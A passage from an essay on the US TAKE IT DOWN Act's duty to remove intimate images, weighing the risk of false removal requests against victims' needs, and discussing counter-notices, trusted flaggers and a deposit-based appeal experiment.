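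EFF also worries that the removal duty covers more than the crime does, and *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the same concern. For example, posting a fake is a crime only if the fake is not a matter of public concern, but the removal duty has no such condition. A social network might therefore have to delete a newsworthy intimate image even if the newspaper that posted it committed no crime.

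Only the person in the image or her representative can make a request, which should exclude most complainants with political motives, but platforms don't have to verify who is complaining, according to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Dutch providers didn't verify who was complaining either. Lawyers' advice may also lead platforms to do more than the Act requires. Orrick recommends that they reduce their legal risk by proactively detecting and blocking intimate images and the accounts that post them.

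Supporters answer that victims had too little help before. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, state governments often struggled to make platforms remove images because the companies were based in another state or abroad, and the FTC has a wider reach. Techdirt itself accepts that the duty could do a lot of good, since many victims fear that anyone who looks them up will find the pictures.

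Some companies say they will be more careful than the Act requires. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*, published as the duty took effect, promises human review of reported cases and a way to appeal. Microsoft lobbied for the Act and can afford such a system. A single fine could close a small forum, which gives the forum more reason to delete whatever people report.

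By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have documented a false request under the Act that removed lawful material. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the Act doesn't require platforms to tell people why their posts were removed, and someone who lost a lawful post may not know that anyone requested its removal. Techdirt has asked platforms to publish data on these requests, including how many removals they later reverse and which companies send requests on behalf of others. That data would show misuse much more clearly than scattered complaints can.

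People are misusing other notice systems. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says that the company, which runs WordPress.com, handled 838 unusable copyright reports from one firm, Enforcity, in the second half of 2025. Enforcity had used AI to generate notices about material that WordPress.com did not host, and it continued after Automattic had repeatedly explained this. Automattic suspects that such firms earn money for each report, valid or not. The notices led to no removals, but they took up staff time that genuine complainants needed. Lawyers and private individuals also cited the EU's Digital Services Act and data protection law to demand that Automattic remove posts they considered defamatory.

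Techdirt expects sending removal requests on victims' behalf to become a growth industry under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If clients pay the companies that do this by the request, the companies will have the same reason to send bad ones.

### Making wrongful removal cost something

A right to a counter-notice helps only people who use it. In a 2019 study that the Stanford list describes, Jon Penney asked 1,296 people how they would respond if a platform removed something they had posted after a legal complaint. Only 34% said they would challenge a removal they thought was wrong, and women were less willing than men. In a 2020 French government survey, by contrast, 58% of people who had experienced a blocked upload said they had contested the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. Both figures are far above the 0.51% of Content ID claims that YouTube users dispute, perhaps because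 losing a whole upload matters more than losing its advertising income.

The copyright version of the procedure would be dangerous for intimate images. A man who had posted a fake of his former partner could file a counter-notice, and the platform would restore the picture after two weeks unless she sued him. An appeal to an independent reviewer while the picture stayed offline would protect an adult performer almost as well, without letting the man force the fake back online. Nas proposed that providers wait at least three working days for the customer's answer before removing anything. That delay might suit a dispute about an old essay, but an intimate image could get most of its remaining views in that time.

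Penalties for false notices work best against a company like Enforcity, which can be identified and sends hundreds of reports. They do little to stop someone who reports anonymously from a free email address. *Lenz* also showed how hard it is to prove that a complainant knew a claim was false. A penalty for careless mistakes would be easier to impose, but it might deter victims who can't prove that they never consented.

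Platforms can instead give priority to complainants with a good record. The Digital Services Act lets national authorities certify expert organisations as trusted flaggers, whose notices platforms must handle first. A flagger must publish a yearly report on its notices and can lose its status if too many of them are poor. On YouTube, approved rightsholders falsely claim ownership much less often than people who use the public web form. A victims' helpline could act as a trusted flagger for fake nudes, which would spare victims much of the reporting. Trusted flaggers reduce the number of doubtful requests, but platforms must still answer victims who report directly and decide what to do about the doubtful requests that remain.

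Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory experiment to test a way of changing platforms' incentives. Some participants played platforms deciding whether to remove content, and others played the creators. Under ordinary notice and takedown, platforms removed too much and creators seldom objected, according to Erickson and Kretschmer's summary of the results. Fiala and Husovec then let creators pay a deposit to challenge a removal before an independent body. A creator who won got the deposit back, and the platform paid. With this option, creators objected more often, platforms stopped removing everything, and the number of correct decisions rose significantly.

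The deposit discourages people from appealing when they know they are in the wrong, and the charge makes mistakes cost the platform money. The average cost of a mistake depends on how many people appeal. If 34% of people with a wrongly removed post appealed, as in Penney's survey, and the platform paid $15 each time it lost, a wrongful removal would cost it about $5 on average, enough to make a $1 review worthwhile in the earlier example. If only 0.51% appealed, the average cost would be less than 8 cents, and the platform would keep removing posts without reviewing them.

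Laboratory participants also don't have to protect a reputation or hide from a former partner. A performer who works under a stage name may not want to identify herself to an appeal body, regardless of the deposit. The Digital Services Act has since created a similar appeal system in Europe. Users can challenge a removal before a certified dispute body for free or for a small fee. The platform pays the fees if it loses, but doesn't have to follow the decision.
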